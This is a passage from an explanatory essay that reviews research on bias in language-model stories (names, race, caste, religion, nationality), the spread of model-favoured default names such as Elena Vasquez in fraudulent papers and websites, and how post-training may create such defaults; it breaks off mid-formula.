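In 2023, language models asked for stories about Americans mostly gave the characters names that are common among White people. The main evidence comes from Shieh and colleagues, who collected their 500,000 stories between August and November of that year from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced all five. Models of that generation often used the names Sarah and John, while newer ones use names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen instead, so the percentages could be quite different for current models.

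The researchers wrote 50 scenarios set in the United States: 15 in classrooms, 15 at work and 20 between friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each scenario has two prompts. One involves no difference in power, such as a story about "an American student who excels in science class". The other adds a weaker character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times at its default settings, in 100 words or less.

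### Stories without a weaker character

When the prompt involved no difference in power, between 71.0% (GPT-3.5, classrooms) and 84.1% (PaLM 2, relationships) of characters were White. The largest share for any other group was 13.2%, for Latine characters in Claude 2.0's relationship stories. Because these figures come from fractional counting, readers would probably have noticed even fewer non-White characters.

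To compare these shares with the US population, Shieh and colleagues use the *representation ratio*:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the comparison population

The researchers use a Census figure of 59.3% for White people, so the White ratios run from 71.0 / 59.3 = 1.20 to 84.1 / 59.3 = 1.42. Hispanic people are 19.1% of the population, so even the 13.2% from Claude 2.0 gives a ratio of 0.69. The researchers also took the median across the five models for each setting. For White characters it was 1.25 in classrooms and 1.34 at work. For the other groups it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. A ratio of 0.22 means the stories have about one character from the group for every four or five expected from its share of the population.

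The low end of that range, 0.22, is for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work. The Census had no such category, so the researchers had to estimate the population share from another dataset. The high end, 0.66, is for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders at work. This is the highest figure for any minority, but it comes from adding up small fractions of names that mostly belong to other groups. The models wrote almost no names that belong to Pacific Islanders more than 24% of the time. The figure for American Indians and Alaska Natives was reached in the same way, and almost none of the names belong to them more than 10% of the time.

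In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the paper with the same counts, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues warn that Florida's voters are an imperfect guide to American names because the state has many elderly residents and Cuban migration has shaped its Latine population. The resulting errors could shift the ratios somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a White share of 84%.

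### When one character needs help

Adding a weaker character changed the names. In the classroom stories without a weaker character, Maria appeared 550 times and Sarah 11,699 times. In the mentoring stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times.

The *subordination ratio* measures this difference:

subordination ratio = group's share of weaker characters / group's share of stronger characters

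A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more in the weaker role. The formula also works for a single name, such as Maria. In 75,000 stories (15 classroom subjects, five models and 1,000 runs), Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times (about 18%) and the star 364 times (0.5%). If nearly every story names both students, her ratio is about 13,580 / 364 = 37.

| Name | Real people with the name | Struggling student | Star student | Ratio |
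|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 72.3% Latine | 13,580 | 364 | 37 |
| Juan | 86.9% Latine | 2,213 | 12 | 184 |
| Jamal | 73.4% Black | 211 | 40 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 71.2% Middle Eastern or North African | 134 | 0 | Undefined |
| Sarah | 83.1% White | 5,939 | 10,925 | 0.54 |
| John | 88.0% White | 3,005 | 5,239 | 0.57 |
| Priya | 68.2% Asian | 21 | 52 | 0.40 |
| Amari | 86.4% Black | 2 | 1,251 | 0.002 |

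Counting names without separating the roles would hide most of this pattern. Across both roles, the mentoring stories have 13,944 Marias and 16,864 Sarahs, which looks like a fairly mixed classroom.

The size of the effect also varied with the setting. Maria's ratio was about 12 at work and 1.6 in relationships. Characters named Priya or Amari were usually star students, but PaLM 2 wrote all of the star students with those names. At work, 490 of the weaker characters were named Priya, and none of the stronger ones were.

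The ratios for whole groups are much smaller than those for Maria and Juan because they include every name that members of the group share with other people. They also vary by gender. In the later version of the paper, the median ratio for Asian women is 0.45 in classrooms, 3.75 at work and 2.18 in relationships. For Asian men it is 7.70 in classrooms, 0.86 at work (a difference from 1 that could easily be chance) and 1.46 in relationships. White women are mostly star students (0.25), and White men are more often in the stronger role at work (0.69).

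### Where ratios in the thousands come from

Shieh and colleagues report that minority characters are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to appear in weak roles than in strong ones. The largest ratio is 1,308.6, for Latine male students in stories by Claude 2.0. Ratios that large result from very few appearances in strong roles.

Juan's ratio of 184 depends on the 12 stories in which he is the star. Six more such stories, out of 75,000, would cut it to 123. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to take the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of roughly

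√(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the two counts. For Maria, this gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 41. For Juan the interval is about 105 to 325. If a name had 1,300 weaker characters and a single stronger one, the interval would run from about 180 to 9,200. In all three cases the direction is beyond doubt, but in the last one the size is little more than a guess. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the stories came from only 15 classroom prompts.

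No star student is named Ahmed, so calculating the name's ratio would mean dividing by zero. For names like this, the researchers used *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small number, usually one, to each count. Adding one gives Ahmed a ratio of 135 / 1 = 135, while adding a half would give 134.5 / 0.5 = 269. Smoothing allows Ahmed to be plotted beside the other names, but its position on the chart depends on the number added.

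The figure of 1,308.6 is the median of ratios calculated at 100 thresholds. For each group and gender, the researchers kept only the names above a threshold, such as names that belong to Latine people more than 60% of the time, and calculated the ratio for those names. They repeated this for every whole percentage from 1 to 100. Using the median avoids having to pick one threshold, and a few extreme thresholds can't affect it much. But high thresholds remove the names that several groups share, which are often the ones that stronger characters have. If the ratio is extreme at more than half of the thresholds, the median is extreme too.

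An invented example shows how sharply this can change the answer. Suppose a model gives the name Gabriel to 100 struggling students and 100 star students, and the name Juan to 500 struggling students and one star student. Suppose 45% of real people named Gabriel and 87% of those named Juan are Latine. For simplicity, the example counts whole characters instead of fractions.

| Thresholds | Names kept | Ratio |
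|---|---|---|
| 1% to 44% | Gabriel and Juan | 600 / 101 = 5.9 |
| 45% to 86% | Juan | 500 / 1 = 500 |
| 87% and above | None | Undefined |

The lower ratio applies at 44 thresholds and the higher one at 42, so the median is 5.9. If only 40% of real Gabriels were Latine, the lower ratio would apply at 39 thresholds and the higher one at 47, and the median would jump to 500 without any change in the stories.

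The direction of these results is safer to report than their size. Across five models, three settings, two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Latine, and Middle Eastern or North African), 104 of the 120 medians were above 1, compared with only one of 30 for White characters. These 150 results aren't independent, since the same few names recur in many of them, but the contrast is too large to come from a handful of rare names.

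### The word "American"

A flaw in the prompts could explain part of the result. In the stories with a weaker character, the word "American" always describes the stronger one, as in an American star student and a struggling student, or an American doctor and a patient. A model may make the second character a foreigner to contrast with the first.

Some of the stories fit this explanation very well. In one by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and a star student called John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. GPT-4 made Ahmed a student from Cairo, and PaLM 2 introduced Priya as a new employee from India who has to adjust to American work culture.

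Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated nationality other than American. They used a language model to link each country to the right character, which it did with about 98% accuracy for the weaker characters in a hand-labelled sample. In the 250,000 stories with unequal roles, 8,919 weaker characters had a foreign nationality or background, about 61.5 times as many as the 145 stronger ones. Some of this gap comes from the prompts, which had already called the stronger character American, so that character counted only if the story added a connection to another country, such as an Italian grandmother.

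In the 250,000 stories without a weaker character, only 210 characters had a stated foreign nationality or background, fewer than one in a thousand. The paper gives this share as 1.8% and compares it with the 14.3% of US residents born abroad, but 1.8% is the share among stories that mention another country. The comparison is weak in any case, because there is little reason to say where a character was born in a 100-word story.

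The researchers then ran the unequal prompts on a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and made the stronger character a person from each of 195 countries in turn. Of the 292,500 stories, 172 gave the weaker character a nationality different from the one in the prompt. This happened in 1.4% of the stories for the United States (21 of 1,500) and 0.05% of those for all other countries combined. If the model generally made the weaker character a foreigner, the rates would be similar for every country, so the tendency seems specific to prompts about Americans.

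Among stories with unequal roles, the rate for the 2023 models was 3.6%, two and a half times the 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model made little difference, because they calculate a rate of 1.8% for the 2023 models. But they divide the 8,919 characters by all 500,000 stories, half of which have no weaker character. The wording had also changed, from "an American doctor" to a doctor from the United States, so either the model or the wording could explain the fall.

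Neither experiment left the nationality out. A prompt about "a star student who mentors a struggling student", or one that calls both students American, would show how much of Maria's ratio of 37 comes from the weaker role alone. The second experiment counted only stated nationalities, not the ethnicity of names, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 Nano still gives the name Maria more often to the struggling student.

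The roles of foreign characters in the 2023 stories are at least as striking as their number. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often people from each country filled each of the 150 possible roles, then grouped countries with similar patterns. They measured variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of characters in each role. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally common roles that would be just as varied.

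| Countries | Most common role | Share with that role | Equally common roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom a software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | A doctor's patient | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | A nurse's patient | 50.5% | 8 |
| 14 countries, including France, Japan and Brazil | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
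| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Student struggling in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

The method groups countries with similar roles, which makes each group look more uniform than a random set of countries would. Some countries also had very few characters, as few as 16 for Iran. Even so, over half of the characters from Kenya, Haiti and similar countries were patients, which the method did not require. No stronger character had a stated connection to any African country.

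GPT-4.1 Nano's stories with a stronger character from a poorer country did not repeat these roles, but they contained other clichés. The researchers compared phrases in stories about developing countries, defined as members of the UN's Group of 77, with phrases in stories about other countries. "Mango tree" and "bustling market" were distinctive of the stories about developing countries, while "final exam" and "star student" were distinctive of the others. In one story, an insurance salesman works in Kabul, where insurance is "a foreign concept to many".

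### Marked and unmarked groups

Linguists call an expression *marked* when it carries an extra label that the ordinary form lacks. "Male nurse" is marked, whereas many people picture a woman when they hear the unmarked "nurse". Similarly, labelling only the Nigerian doctor in a story treats some other background as normal.

*Marked Personas* (2023) turned this idea into a test. The test involves prompting a model to describe people from a named group, such as Black women, and people from groups that usually go unmarked, such as White people or men, then finding the words that distinguish the two sets of descriptions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes than people answering the same prompts did, and the distinctive words for groups other than White people and men tended to make them seem exotic or set apart. Because the prompt names the group, the test measures how a model portrays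 Black women, for example, but not how often it would make a character a Black woman when the prompt leaves that open.

The models themselves added the few explicit labels in the 2023 stories, and the labels came with very narrow roles. Twelve of the 13 stories that mention an Inuit person are about a sick patient. In 68 of the 109 stories that contain the term "Native American", it is only a topic students learn about in class. In 18 of the 19 stories where a Native American has the stronger role, the character teaches a friend a traditional craft such as making dreamcatchers.

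In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund read model-written stories in Swedish and English and likewise found that models often treat dominant identities as the default. They add that safety measures may make a model treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. If so, the model would avoid labels for minorities, and the unlabelled majority would remain the default. Similarly, models in the previous section called talking animals "it" or "he" but hardly ever "she".

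*StereoTales* (2026) combines a stated trait with open-ended storytelling on a much larger scale, with about 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages. Each prompt states one trait of the character and leaves the others open. The results therefore show what a model adds to that trait, or

P(other traits | prompt, stated trait)

and not how often the trait appears when the prompt leaves everything open. The two can differ greatly. In an invented example, a model might write one Muslim character in every 1,000 open-ended stories, yet make 900 of 1,000 characters shopkeepers when the prompt says they are Muslim. The first number describes who is missing from the stories, and the second describes a stereotype that few users would encounter unless they asked for a Muslim character.

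### Caste and religion in Indian stories

The American categories are of little use in India, where religion and caste matter more. Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups that originated in Hinduism but also exists among Indians of other religions. The government sorts the more than 3,000 castes and subcastes into broad categories for its affirmative action programmes. The Scheduled Castes include the Dalits and make up about 25% of the population. The Scheduled Tribes, communities outside the caste system, make up 9%, and the Other Backward Classes, a middle group that still faces disadvantage, make up 35%. Everyone else belongs to the General castes, which have the highest status.

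Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in four Indian states: Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west. They chose these rituals because religion and caste usually affect how families perform them.

Half of the prompts asked only for a story about the ritual, and the researchers used these to study religion. The other half also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The caste results therefore show which castes the model chooses when asked to mention caste, not what it would do without that request.

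Each prompt had three versions, with 100 stories for every combination. In the baseline version, every story came from a new conversation. The other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another story" or "a different story". They did not ask the model to vary religion or caste, because a model told to change the religion would just follow the instruction.

The researchers coded all the stories by hand, without relying on the characters' names. For religion, they looked for named rituals, gods, holy texts and places of worship. They coded a story as Hindu if it mentioned Vedic chants or prasad (food that Hindus share after temple prayers), and as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque. Other religions were rare, so they combined them with tribal traditions into one category. They set aside about 8% of the stories as unclear. They checked each caste named in a story against the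 official central and state lists. If a name was on neither list and a web search found nothing close, they recorded it as invented by the model.

This avoids many of the problems with inferring ethnicity from names, but a Muslim family in a story with no mosque or Islamic ritual could end up in the unclear category. The word "ritual" may also steer an English-language model towards Hindu ceremonies, and none of the prompts used a different word, such as "celebration".

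### General castes and mixed marriages

In the baseline birth stories, the General castes were overrepresented in all four states. They exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 in Odisha, where the gap was smallest. In the death stories, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. With 100 stories per combination, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, so sampling noise can't explain these gaps.

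Asking for more stories changed the mix of castes, but not in a consistent direction. When Seth and colleagues asked for "another" birth story, the General castes fell below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed above it in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. When they asked for "a different" one, the mix in Rajasthan came close to that of the population, but the General castes were above their share in the other three states. In Uttar Pradesh, one of these prompts still produced birth stories in which the General castes exceeded their share by 43 points.

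The significance tests for these two versions are less reliable than those for the baseline, because the model could see its earlier stories, so the 100 answers were not independent. Running several separate series for each state would show how much the results vary between series.

More variety also brought more mistakes. In Odisha, 18.2% of the caste names were invented, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% in the other states. Many of the additional stories there described a "tribal" ritual without naming a tribe. These stories would score as more diverse in a count of categories, even though they don't describe any particular community.

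The wedding stories had far more marriages between castes than there are in reality, where many families still oppose them. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the caste of the bride and groom separately. If so, the share of mixed couples would be

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the share of each caste category. Using the national figures above and leaving out the Scheduled Tribes, as the researchers did, the shares are about 34% General, 38% Other Backward Classes and 27% Scheduled Castes. The formula then gives 66% mixed couples. The same calculation with each state's own shares came fairly close to the rates in the stories. But it should really use the shares of castes in the stories, which were very different from those in the population, so the match is only suggestive. It does illustrate a limit of counting groups one character at a time, since a set of stories could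 match every caste's share of the population and still pair people in ways that are rare in India.

### Religion and requests for variety

Asking the model for another story, or a different one, changed religion much less than caste. In the baseline stories, Hindus were significantly overrepresented for all three rituals in all four states. They remained so in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh after either request. The share of Hindu stories fell noticeably only in Odisha, where most of the corresponding increase was in stories about tribal rituals, with little in those about Muslim ones. This may be because tribes are 22% of Odisha's population, the highest share of the four states.

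A model asked for a different story can follow the instruction by changing the village, the family or the ceremony while keeping the religion the same. Someone who wants a religiously mixed set of stories about India therefore can't get one just by asking for variety. Seth and colleagues note that directly requesting a Muslim wedding works, but that this requires the user to know what is missing.

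They also propose a "winner-take-all" explanation, in which a small majority in the training text becomes an overwhelming one in the output. Muslims are 14% of India's population and much digitised text is by or about them, yet they hardly appear in the stories. The researchers did not measure how often each religion's rituals appear in the training text, so they can't tell how much of the imbalance the model added. They used a temperature of 1, so any amplification must have been in the model's probabilities before sampling.

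## Default names in published text

The experiments described so far count names in text that researchers requested. People also publish what chatbots write for them, often without changing the names. Names that models favour now appear in research repositories, on company websites and on books.

Brzozowski and Chung looked for such text by identifying each model's preferred names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen for Claude, and then searching for those names online. The idea came from an earlier project on models given extra training on text by Claude. An invented scientist called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in that project across five unrelated subjects, so the researchers searched for her online.

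Their Google searches for the Claude names found 515 pages, and 89% had both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in the title or description. That figure is weak evidence because many of the queries contained both names. All 816 pages in the Elara Voss collection mention Elara Voss, but all seven queries included her name. A search for particular names returns pages that contain them, whoever wrote the pages. A search that left the names out provides better evidence.

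### The Zenodo records

Zenodo is a free research repository operated by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone with an account can upload a paper and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that scholarly databases use to track publications. Brzozowski and Chung had noticed two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, on papers credited to the default names. Neither title has an exact match in Crossref, a large register of scholarly publications. The researchers searched Zenodo for the two titles without entering any author's name.

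The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, and their authors had linked them to the published versions. The other 1,655 had no such link. Their listed publication dates ranged from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, logged 99% of them in March and April 2026. Before then, one or two had appeared each month. Brzozowski and Chung count 991 uploads in March and 666 in April, which add up to two more than their total of 1,655, a negligible error. About 27 uploads a day for two months suggests that someone used a script.

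Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Liam Chen had 74 and Sofia Jensen had 48. Eight Italian-sounding names, including Giulia Esposito, had exactly 17 papers each, which would be unlikely if they were real researchers.

Brzozowski and Chung call the dates proof of deliberate backdating. But a gap between the two dates is normal when researchers upload old papers, and it is suspicious here only because the journals seem to be fake. Both journals have working websites that publish PDFs, but they claim an ISSN (a journal's serial number) that belongs to an established Chinese journal, and the DOIs they issue do not resolve. The fake journals, the dates and the burst of uploads together make a strong case that the records are fraudulent. They are weaker evidence that a language model wrote the papers, since Brzozowski and Chung do not report testing the text.

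The search was also not completely independent of the names. The researchers chose these journals because they had seen them alongside default names, so they could expect to find Elena Vasquez somewhere in the results, though they had less reason to expect her at the top. But she is the only one of the five most frequent authors whose name the experiments had predicted. Her papers are less than 5% of the total, so searching Zenodo for her name alone would have missed the rest.

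By May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records. The papers cite real research but had not yet added to its citation counts.

### ResearchGate and the control surnames

On ResearchGate, a networking site where academics post their work, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with default names. They reviewed the records by hand and kept those whose authors they could not trace to a real person. One profile, which ResearchGate had verified through a Nigerian university's email address, lists 35 papers on subjects as different as oil refining, farming and medical imaging. None has a citation. At least three list Elena Vasquez as a co-author, and one of those also lists Aris Thorne, a name Gemini often uses.

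The researchers compared the default surnames with others of similar origin to check whether any set of surnames would give similar results. They used Ramirez for Vasquez, Liu for Chen, Eze for Okafor, Fletcher for Thorne, Ivanova for Petrova and Weber for Voss. They searched for pairs of surnames and counted the matching pages by month. The control surnames appeared on between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The count for the default surnames started at a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026.

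The comparison with control surnames is the paper's best answer to the objection that searching for particular names will always turn them up, but it was uneven. For each query, the researchers collected up to 30 results for the default names and only up to ten for the controls. With 15 control queries, the controls could have produced at most 150 pages over the whole period, an average of about five a month. That limit could have hidden a rise in the control surnames. It doesn't easily explain the sudden rise in the default surnames, so the surge is probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until someone repeats both searches with the same limit on results.

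### Invented staff and customers

A website about reasoning skills presents Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okonkwo as its faculty. Claude Opus 4 also tended to produce these three names together. In Vasquez's portrait, a feather quill floats above the desk, the kind of mistake image generators make. A volcano education site that predates language models now has a team page that credits Vasquez with spending three months on the rim of a volcano and Chen with seeing eleven eruptions.

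The staff page of a therapy practice in Toronto lists Vasquez, Okonkwo and Sarah Chen. Their photographs load directly from Unsplash, a library of free stock pictures, where Brzozowski and Chung found the originals. A real clinic might use stock photographs as placeholders, so the pictures alone don't prove that the therapists are invented. But in every case they describe, Brzozowski and Chung also looked for a person with that name, in that field and at that institution, and found nobody. They acknowledge that some names they classify as invented could still belong to real researchers.

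Framer, a company that sells website designs, offers a customer testimonial template whose sample reviewers include Elena Vasquez, Daniel Okonkwo and Victoria Chen. Website owners who forget to replace the samples publish those names, even if they never used a language model themselves.

404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes two other cases. Research Gold, a company that advertised medical research by humans but sold AI-generated work, had a supposed founder named Elena Vasquez, whom it removed from its site after 404 Media reported on the company. In the second case, a false rumour on Facebook claimed that Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents killed in January 2026, had lost his job for misconduct. The rumour quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", who does not exist.

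### Books, music and videos

The name Elias Thorne appears online as that of many different authors and characters. On Amazon, the software engineer Daniel May found it credited as the author of alternative cancer handbooks, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. 404 Media also found an Elias Thorne who is an archaeologist in a fantasy series and another who is a musician with albums of birdsong. In a YouTube video, he is an 83-year-old sergeant major. On one website, he owns a reptile sanctuary and is shot by his wife, and on another, he is the richest man in Ohio and dies with twelve dollars.

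These examples show how widely the name has spread, but not how many such works there are. Later articles add little. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?*, for instance, relies on examples that May and 404 Media had already found.

Elara Voss is also the name of both a character and a credited author. In *Who is Elara Voss?*, Read calls such names "promptonyms" and suggests that this one is the most common. *Elara Voss*, an author page on the bookselling site AbeBooks, describes a debut novelist from Vancouver who enjoys hiking and stargazing. The page does not show whether she is a real person, a pen name or an invention.

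Brzozowski and Chung count 88 books on Amazon under a different pen name. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are the recurring heroes of one series under that name. The researchers believe that a model also wrote the author's biography.

### What a name shows about a text

Readers already treat some names as a warning. According to Author Media's *Week Ending May 22, 2026* (2026), Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing lists Elara Voss. How much a name reveals depends on how often models use it, how many people have it and how common machine-written text is in the place where it appears. For a biography with a given name,

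odds of machine authorship = odds before seeing the name × P(name | machine) / P(name | person)

The table uses invented figures for a million biographies, 10,000 of which are machine-written.

| | Rare among people | Common among people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written biographies with the name | 1,000 | 300 |
| Other biographies with the name | 99 | 990 |
| Chance that a biography with the name is machine-written | 91% | 23% |

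The name Elara Voss is closer to the case in the first column, and Sarah Chen to the second. Even a rare name is weak evidence that a text is machine-written when almost all texts are genuine. If only one biography in 100,000 were machine-written, the probability in the first column would fall from 91% to about 1%.

The chance can also change as parents give the names to real children. Elara, for example, is becoming less rare. Appellation Mountain (2025), a website about baby names, places it just outside the 1,000 most popular names in the United States, and Author Media reports that its use nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

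NetGalley, a service that gives reviewers early copies of books, lists a science fiction novel by Elias Voss with characters called Aris Thorne and Elara Vance. Three default names suggest more strongly than one that a model was used, but the names may be the only part that came from it, since a novelist can ask a chatbot for names and write the rest alone.

Brzozowski and Chung also propose using names to identify which model wrote a text, and when. They told 404 Media that papers by Elena Vasquez probably came from Claude Sonnet 4, but their own results make that doubtful. If all nine Claude versions had written the same number of single-expert texts, Sonnet 4 would account for only about 31% of those with her name.

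The dates are no more precise. Default surnames from Claude, Gemini and GPT all surged on ResearchGate in the same month, although the models came out at different times. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that many producers of fake papers started at once, so the surge can't date any particular model. Two of the ResearchGate papers that list Elena Vasquez are from October 2024, seven months before Sonnet 4's release. If those dates are right, an earlier model probably used the name as well, but the experiments didn't include any earlier version of Claude.

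Statistical patterns in the wording may identify a model better than names do. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) builds a fingerprint of a book from its tokens and finds the closest match among books by known models. In a plot of these fingerprints, books by the same model group together even when their genres differ. Replacing Elena Vasquez with another character removes the name but not this kind of evidence.

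### Published names and the wider population

These findings show that people often leave the default names in place, which controlled prompts cannot show. It is harder to tell how many people do so. The 1,655 Zenodo records look like the work of one operator or a small group, so they may reflect a single decision to accept the model's names. A website template can likewise repeat one designer's choice across many sites.

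The findings also can't show the gender or ethnic make-up of machine-written text in general. The researchers searched for names they already knew, so the counts mainly reflect which names were on their list. If they had searched only for Elena Vasquez, every character they found would have had a woman's name and a Spanish surname. The searches also miss any text whose author changed the name, and they can't distinguish characters a model named Sarah or John from real people with those names.

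A different sample would help only if someone could also identify the machine-written texts. FlowingData (2026) reports that two business school professors examined data on 10 million Amazon books and found that more than 300,000 new e-books a month were appearing by the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 in 2022. Amazon disputes that growth but would not share its own figures. A researcher could draw a random sample of those books, identify the machine-written ones without using names, and tally their characters' names, genders and ethnicities. The results would describe machine-written books in one large market, but not the stories that people generate and never publish.

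### Whether the names return to training data

Pages about Elena Vasquez could enter the training text of later models and make them use the name more often. Author Media presents this as the established cause of Elara Voss's popularity, citing a thread on X. IFLScience warns that AI can "contaminate itself with its own drivel". Neither offers a test showing that published pages changed the names a model chose.

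There is better evidence that a default name can pass from one model to another when developers deliberately train on machine-written text. The name Dr. Elena Rodriguez reached other models this way. Hamilton told 404 Media that something similar happened with Elias. WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, has 166 that contain the name, and Hamilton believes that models trained on it copied the style and passed it on through newer datasets. In both cases, the text went into a training set without first circulating as a book or a web page.

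Author Media also cites a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Shumailov and colleagues found that training on machine-written text makes models' output less varied. That makes a feedback loop plausible, but real training sets mix old and new text by people and machines, and developers can filter them.

The record for Elena Vasquez doesn't show a loop so far. The name's share of Claude's single-expert answers was lower in every later version tested than in Sonnet 4, even as the name spread online. This is weak evidence against a loop, because six of the nine versions predate the surge of December 2025 and could not have learned from it. Brzozowski expects models from different companies to eventually pick up one another's names from the web. If that happens, the name Elena Vasquez will become more common and less useful for identifying Claude.

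## Evidence on where the defaults come from

Model-written text online can't be why Elara or Elena Vasquez first became a default, because a model has to overuse a name before its users can spread it. The name might be common among real people, in books and web text, or in the examples that developers use for post-training. It might also be fairly rare in all of these and become a default because of how models learn from preferences.

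### Real people, novels and the web

The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain the newer names. Elara, for example, is far more common in the English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected than any name is in the birth registers. Popularity better explains the choices of the 2023 models, which often used Sarah and John.

Hamilton and Mimno tested whether the defaults could come from books and web text. They took the 11 words that recur most in their generated stories, including Elias, Mara and Elara, and counted them in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, stories from Reddit, and the public training data of OLMo 3. The table gives uses per million words.

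| Text | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Stories on Reddit | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Web non-fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Web fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Non-fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 21.7 | 108 |
| Generated stories, all four models | 2,428 | 5,200 | 1,221 |
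| Generated stories, OLMo 3 only | 893 | 85 | 6,626 |

Even compared with web fiction, Elias is about 600 times as frequent in the generated stories.

The figures for web fiction could be too low, because Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. In a test with equal amounts of each, about a quarter of the passages it labelled fiction were not fiction. Fiction is rarer on the web, so that share is probably higher there. If only 5% of web documents were fiction, the same error rates would put the true figure for Elias at about 15 per million words instead of 4, which is still far below 2,428.

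### Stories in the post-training data

The names are more common in OLMo 3's post-training stories, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words, compared with 88.3% of the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data does not explain the default.

The pooled figure of 2,428 is a poor comparison for OLMo's training data, however, because it includes three models from companies that don't publish theirs. The stories OLMo writes use Elara 61 times as often as the stories in its post-training data, Elias 17 times as often and Mara 4 times as often. In both sets of stories, Elara is the most common of the three names, followed by Elias and then Mara. In the novels and the web fiction, Mara is the most common and Elara the least. The order of three names would match by chance one time in six, so the match is only weak evidence,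 but post-training text may have influenced which name OLMo uses most, even if the name's frequency in that text can't explain the size of its lead.

Overall frequency may also be the wrong measure. A default depends on which names follow an open request such as "Write a story", and many requests leave no choice of name. Hamilton and Mimno list fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons among the main topics in the post-training stories, and characters in fan fiction usually have names already. If only one story in ten left the name open, and all 3,053 stories with a typical word were among them, those stories would make up 39% of the open ones. The share would reach 88% only if about one story in 23 left the name open.

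Hamilton and Mimno offer another explanation, which they present as speculation and did not test. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult material, and later training may teach the model to avoid both. Harmless stories about lighthouse keepers would then have an influence out of proportion to their number.

The 11 words become more common in the later stages of post-training. At least one appears in 3.0% of the stories the model writes after supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning). The share rises to 8.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 10.9% after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers.

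This pattern is only weak evidence that preference training had an effect. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the better answer in each pair, while DPO trains on the difference between the two. If Elara is just as common in the worse answers, the pairs would do little to change how often the model uses the name. The count also includes words that aren't names, such as "baker" and "mayor".

Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate Hamilton and Mimno's research when they call it "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words but did not train a model without those documents to see whether it used the words less often. That experiment would be possible with OLMo, since its data are public.

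Explanations for other names, several of which Brzozowski and Chung review, have even less support. Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from science fiction datasets, but did not identify Aris Thorne, the full name that Gemini often uses. Read suggests that Elara Voss draws on two video game characters, one surnamed Voss in *World of Warcraft* and one named Elara in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. Wattenberg points to the sound of the name Elara. These could explain why a name was available, but not why the model produced it instead of thousands of others.

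### How preference training can sharpen a tendency

Preference training can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. People or another model compare answers, and their choices determine each answer's score, called a reward. Training then raises the average reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters reward familiar text as well as good text:

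reward = quality + α log P(answer)

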